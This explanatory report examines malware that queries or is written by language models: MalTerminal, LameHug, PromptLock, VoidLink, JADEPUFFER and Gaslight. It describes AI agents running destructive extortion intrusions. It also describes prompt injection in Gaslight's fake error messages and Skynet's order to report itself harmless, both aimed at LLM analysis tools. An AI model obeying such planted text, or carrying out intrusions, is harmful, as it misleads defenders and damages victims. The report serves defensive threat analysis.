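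The report discusses MalTerminal, PromptLock and QuietVault and draws a milder conclusion than the September claim. It does not mention that claim, so it is not a retraction, and it covers all the ways ransomware groups use models, from phishing to negotiation, as well as malware that queries one. The two statements are compatible if "qualitative shift" describes how a program gets its code and how defenders must look for it, but they are hard to reconcile if the phrase means that attackers can now do much more.

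SentinelLABS had also become more confident about MalTerminal's origin. In December it said that traces in the program "strongly suggested" a security researcher or company had developed it. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* calls it "almost certainly non-hostile experimentation", partly because of a malware-analysis feature like FalconShield's. If that is right, the September post's main discovery was not an example of an adversary's tradecraft. PromptLock was not one either, so the argument would depend mostly on LameHug.

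SentinelLABS admits that outsiders see little of what attackers do with models. Most of the evidence comes from model providers' periodic reports, though victims occasionally find traces after a break-in. Attackers who run their own models would not appear in the providers' reports. SentinelLABS expected early LLM-enabled malware to become stealthier over the following 12 to 24 months, a period ending in December 2027.

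The evidence from the first part of that period mostly shows faster work. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development during the previous quarter. This is a more modest claim than the "new operational phase" Google had announced in November.

Unit 42's August 2026 survey supports the same conclusion. Proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' submissions made up the overwhelming majority of its 405 samples. About 97% of the samples existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated computers on which analysts run suspicious files. If querying a model gave malware a large advantage, criminals would probably have adopted it more visibly by then. But the survey can't settle how capable the technique is, because it measures how often samples turn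 up and not what the best of them can do.

Unit 42 also says that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". This is a fair description of FunkSec and other AI-written malware, but not of LameHug, which has to wait for a model's answer before it can run the commands. The survey included fake AI brands and AI-written code as well as programs that query models, so a conclusion about the whole collection may not hold for each kind.

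The strongest recent evidence of new capability comes from attackers who use models outside their malware. Cisco Talos collected logs of prompts that attackers had left on computers running tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Some attackers had used the models to write what Talos calls "very sophisticated code" with clear malicious intent. An attacker who uses a model this way gets its help without making the malware rely on a fragile connection to the model.

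Agents avoid the weakness of a fixed program in another way, because the model can try something else when a step fails. In August 2026 SentinelLABS published "The Model Is the Malware", an analysis of four intrusions by AI agents. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern*, which appears to reproduce it, says the cases differed in almost every respect except that "no individual piece of tooling mattered very much". The model's ability to choose and combine tools mattered more. LLM-enabled malware was supposed to adapt in this way, but in these cases the model directed the whole intrusion, whereas LameHug had used one to fill in a few commands.

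## How new the technique is

SentinelLABS said that MalTerminal may be the earliest known malware to use a large language model. People often add the broader claims that no earlier malware produced its code while running and that AI has changed what "advanced" malware means. These three claims need different evidence, and MalTerminal has little bearing on the last.

### "Earliest known" and "first"

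An outdated web address and GPT-4's release date suggest that MalTerminal was written between March and November 2023. LameHug and PromptLock became public in the summer of 2025, so MalTerminal is probably the oldest of the three, although it was disclosed last.

"Earliest known" allows for older programs that nobody has found. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro were more cautious, writing "potentially the earliest known". Some of the press dropped the caution. *Sentinelone finds malterminal malware using OpenAI GPT-4* (Çıtak, 2025) called it the "first known malware" to use GPT-4 this way. It also described the old address as deactivated rather than deprecated. This affects estimates of the program's age, because a program that relied on a deactivated address would almost have to be older than the change.

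VirusTotal records when it first received each file, so an upload date in 2023 would rule out the possibility that someone wrote MalTerminal later from an old tutorial. The argument that The Hacker News quotes relies on the address instead.

BlackMamba is almost certainly older than MalTerminal. The security company HYAS described BlackMamba in early March 2023, and MalTerminal needs GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March. BlackMamba was a proof-of-concept keylogger (a program that records what someone types) that requested its keylogging code from OpenAI when it ran. On 16 March, SentinelOne (2023) published a video on stopping "BlackMamba-style" attacks. SentinelOne's own demonstration was AI-written malware, not LLM-enabled malware like HYAS's original, because its staff got the code from ChatGPT by hand and packaged it before running it.

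SentinelLABS could reasonably leave out BlackMamba because it was a laboratory demonstration, but it later concluded that a researcher or security company had probably made MalTerminal too. If proofs of concept count, BlackMamba has the better claim to be first. Excluding them probably rules out MalTerminal as well, which makes LameHug the earliest known case. MalTerminal may still be the oldest such program that researchers found by hunting rather than through an announcement by its makers.

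### Malware that changed itself before language models

Malware authors were changing their code to defeat signatures more than thirty years ago. In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote a virus called 1260 that encrypted itself and varied its decryption routine from one infection to the next, partly to show that scanners could not rely on fixed patterns. Simile, a virus from 2002, rewrote its whole body by replacing instructions with others that had the same effect, and most of its code was for doing this.

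Downloading code after infection is old too. Hybris, a worm that appeared in 2000, could fetch new components from a public internet newsgroup, so its author could change its behavior after releasing it. He didn't need his own server, which is one of the advantages SentinelLABS saw in using a commercial model.

LLM-enabled malware can request a function by describing its goal in a sentence and receive code that no person has written. Simile could express the same instructions in many forms but could not produce a function that its author had never written. Hybris could acquire a new function, but only after its author had written and posted it. The newer method is less reliable than Simile's, since Simile's rewriting rules were designed to preserve what the code did and a model's output has no such guarantee.

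Generating code at run time gives malware a new ability only when the request to the model depends on what the program finds. MalTerminal uses the technique to do something old. Its user chooses between ransomware and a reverse shell, and a server offering two ready-made files would work nearly as well. The New York University prototype behind PromptLock is a better example of something new, because its model decided what to do after examining the victim's files.

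### VoidLink and the meaning of "advanced"

Security researchers use the term "advanced persistent threats", or APTs, for well-resourced hacking groups, most of which work for states. Researchers often judge a group's resources by the quality of its malware. VoidLink, a framework for attacking Linux cloud servers, showed that this method can now badly mislead them.

The security company Check Point published two articles about VoidLink in January 2026. The first, *VoidLink*, credited "Chinese-affiliated developers" with a high level of expertise in several programming languages. The second, *VoidLink* (2026), concluded that an AI model had written almost all of VoidLink, probably under one person's direction.

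Check Point learned this from a directory the developer had left open on a server. It held source code, planning documents and files that TRAE SOLO, an AI programming assistant, had saved automatically. The plans described about 30 weeks of work by three teams. But a test report dated 4 December 2025, a week after the earliest plan, described a working program of more than 88,000 lines, although the developer seems to have given the model a small existing codebase to start from.

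Check Point then gave the recovered specifications to a model in the standard version of TRAE, and the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This result supports Check Point's account of how the developer worked, but it doesn't show how much skill the project required, because the researchers started with the finished specifications. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) credits the developer with "deep security knowledge" and a disciplined way of working. VoidLink is therefore good evidence that one person can now produce polished malware, but much weaker evidence that a non-expert can.

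Searching the malware for keys and prompts would not have revealed the AI's role. Check Point describes no request to a model from the running malware, and the developer's instructions were on the server, not in the program. Without the open directory, outsiders might never have learned that AI was involved. Check Point Research asks how many other frameworks have the same history but left no trace of it.

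### Guerrero-Saade's statements in 2026

Guerrero-Saade and his co-hosts discussed VoidLink on 23 January in the Security Conversations episode *Cheap, AI-generated zero-days and the real meaning of 'advanced' malware* (2026). The episode notes present a "collapsing line between elite APT operations and everyday threat actors" as a topic for all three hosts, but don't include any host's definition of "advanced". Guerrero-Saade's own view of VoidLink is unclear.

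The same is true of two later episodes. Security Conversations' *The disappointing death of big-game APT reporting* (2026), from May, lists "AI, Easter eggs, and the loss of malware artistry" among its topics. The notes for 5 June, Security Conversations' *Fast16, Fanny, and Stuxnet* (2026), list "AI eating reverse engineering" and the question of what would happen if anyone could reverse engineer anything for $5. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form. These headings show what the hosts discussed, but not which of them regretted the loss of artistry or thought the $5 price was realistic.

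One set of notes, Security Conversations' *LLMs writing exploits, engineers losing skills* (2026), does name Guerrero-Saade, as "Juanito". According to these notes, he argued in April for AI-generated operating systems that never run anyone else's code. Such a system would shut out much malware, which is usually somebody else's code, if its users could trust the model that wrote everything. The proposal would use code generation for defence, whereas attackers have used it at run time to get past defences.

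He made his clearest statement on malware analysis in June, at the Infosecurity Europe conference in London. Witts (2026), in *AI Has Changed The Speed And Scale Of Cyberattacks*, reports that he said AI multiplies what skilled practitioners can do but does not replace their expertise. He said a task that had taken the best reverse engineer he knew several weeks now took hours, with the right tools and an expert supervising. He urged security leaders to invest in technical staff and give them their own AI budgets. He also warned that if the security community did not say what it needed from AI, the leading AI companies would "insist on what's convenient for them to sell".

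Guerrero-Saade's emphasis had shifted since 2025. He had called AI a "force multiplier" for attackers, who he expected to benefit long before defenders did. SentinelOne (2025) quoted him in November as saying, "We've essentially commoditized evaluative power", and the company's summary of his keynote that year presented widely available evaluation as a way for defenders to stop depending on scarce experts. By June 2026 he was applying "force multiplier" to defenders and insisting that experts were still needed. The positions are compatible if AI lets a few experts do far more work, and he is not known to have said that he changed his mind.

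The benchmark he published with Bernadett-Shapiro in July offers some support for keeping the experts. They built it from an investigation of fast16, a Windows toolkit from 2005 that sabotaged software for modelling nuclear weapons, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*. Only one public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the benchmark, according to Security Conversations' podcast notes, *OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, reward hacking ethics, benchmarking fast16*. Its August notes, *Inside OpenAI's Black Hat Confession*, mention an unpublished test in which Opus 5 got stuck at 25%. Stronger models have followed, so those scores are already old. But "advanced" used to mean hard to understand as well as hard to build, as fast16 was, and a model that can finish such an investigation weakens the first part of that definition.

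### JADEPUFFER

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported an extortion attack it named JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the attacker entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and used the compromised machine to reach a database server. The attack encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The code displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records by paying.

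Sysdig inferred that an AI agent was in charge without seeing the model or its instructions. It based this on more than 600 pieces of code, many with comments explaining why a particular database was worth destroying. When a login failed, the attacker corrected the specific fault with 15 lines of code 31 seconds later. The attacker also acted on text planted in the target, in a way that made sense only if something had understood it.

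This is strong evidence that a model wrote the code and reacted to errors, but weaker evidence about how much a person did between steps. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, cites Aaron Walton of Expel, who points out that a human still directs the model and that the person in this case looked unskilled. Scholes also says the attacker gave no Bitcoin address, but the note Sysdig recovered contains one. The address is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation and also a working wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the model had recalled it or the operator had supplied it.

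Clark calls JADEPUFFER the first documented "agentic ransomware", a claim that can be disputed in the same way as MalTerminal's title. According to SentinelOne, Anthropic had already reported in August 2025 that an extortionist was using Claude Code to break into organisations, choose which data to steal and set the ransom. Clark's claim therefore depends on the agent having run the whole operation. He also says none of its individual techniques was novel.

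A search for embedded keys could easily mislead an investigator here, because the agent was collecting other people's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Its own key and prompt were presumably on the attacker's systems, where a file search would not find them. Clark suggests that defenders look for the explanatory comments instead. This method resembles prompt hunting and has a similar weakness, since an attacker can tell the model to leave the comments out.

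### Gaslight

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a backdoor for Macs that the laboratory links, with high confidence, to North Korean-aligned activity. The backdoor can steal browser data and stored passwords, and it lets its operator run commands. It also contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, exhausted memory and similar failures. They are formatted like the markers an analysis tool might put around a suspicious file before passing it to an LLM. If the model treats them as real, it might abandon the analysis.

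SentinelLABS inferred this purpose from the text and reports no test in which the messages fooled a tool. Virus Bulletin's *AI in malware* describes an earlier attempt, a crude prototype called Skynet that was uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. Skynet contained a direct order to report that it was harmless, but this did not work on the leading models that researchers tried. Gaslight's author used many false errors instead.

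Gaslight does not query a model, so it needs no model key for a rule to find. The token for its Telegram control channel is also missing from the file, because the operator supplies it at run time. Prompt hunting is more likely to work, since the fake messages are in the program, but a rule that looks for an instruction assigning the model a role could miss them because they are written as error messages. To find MalTerminal, SentinelLABS passed the prompts it found to a small LLM for scoring. That method is risky with Gaslight, whose messages are meant to mislead LLMs that analyze it. SentinelLABS now advises people who build LLM-based analysis tools to treat everything in a sample as hostile input.

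### A passing form or a lasting class

VoidLink's developer used a model before releasing the malware, and JADEPUFFER's operator used one from outside the victim's network. Neither left a key and a prompt in a file, where defenders could find them and cancel the key. Trend Micro, another security company, describes JADEPUFFER as part of AI's move from assistant to operator. On this view, MalTerminal belongs to a short period when calling a model from inside a program was the easiest way to automate an attack.

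Unit 42's August 2026 survey fits that view. Some of the ransomware it collected demanded payment to the first Bitcoin address ever used, from which nobody can recover money. Many other samples targeted only the author's own machine or a private network. People were still experimenting with the technique, but few had found a criminal use for it.

One reason this class of malware may last is that agents like JADEPUFFER's need a connection to the victim. In an earlier article, Unit 42 distinguished malware that uses AI for remote decisions from malware that uses it for local ones. A program inside a network cut off from the internet cannot consult an outside agent, so any model it uses has to be there already or arrive with it. PromptLock's model takes up more than ten gigabytes, which is a lot to bring in unnoticed, but more and more computers already have AI tools installed.

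The evidence so far favours the first view for programs like MalTerminal, which contain a commercial API key and a readable prompt. Malware that uses a model on the victim's own machine has better prospects, but it would still need instructions in some form. The closest existing example is QuietVault, which carries a prompt but needs no key of its own.
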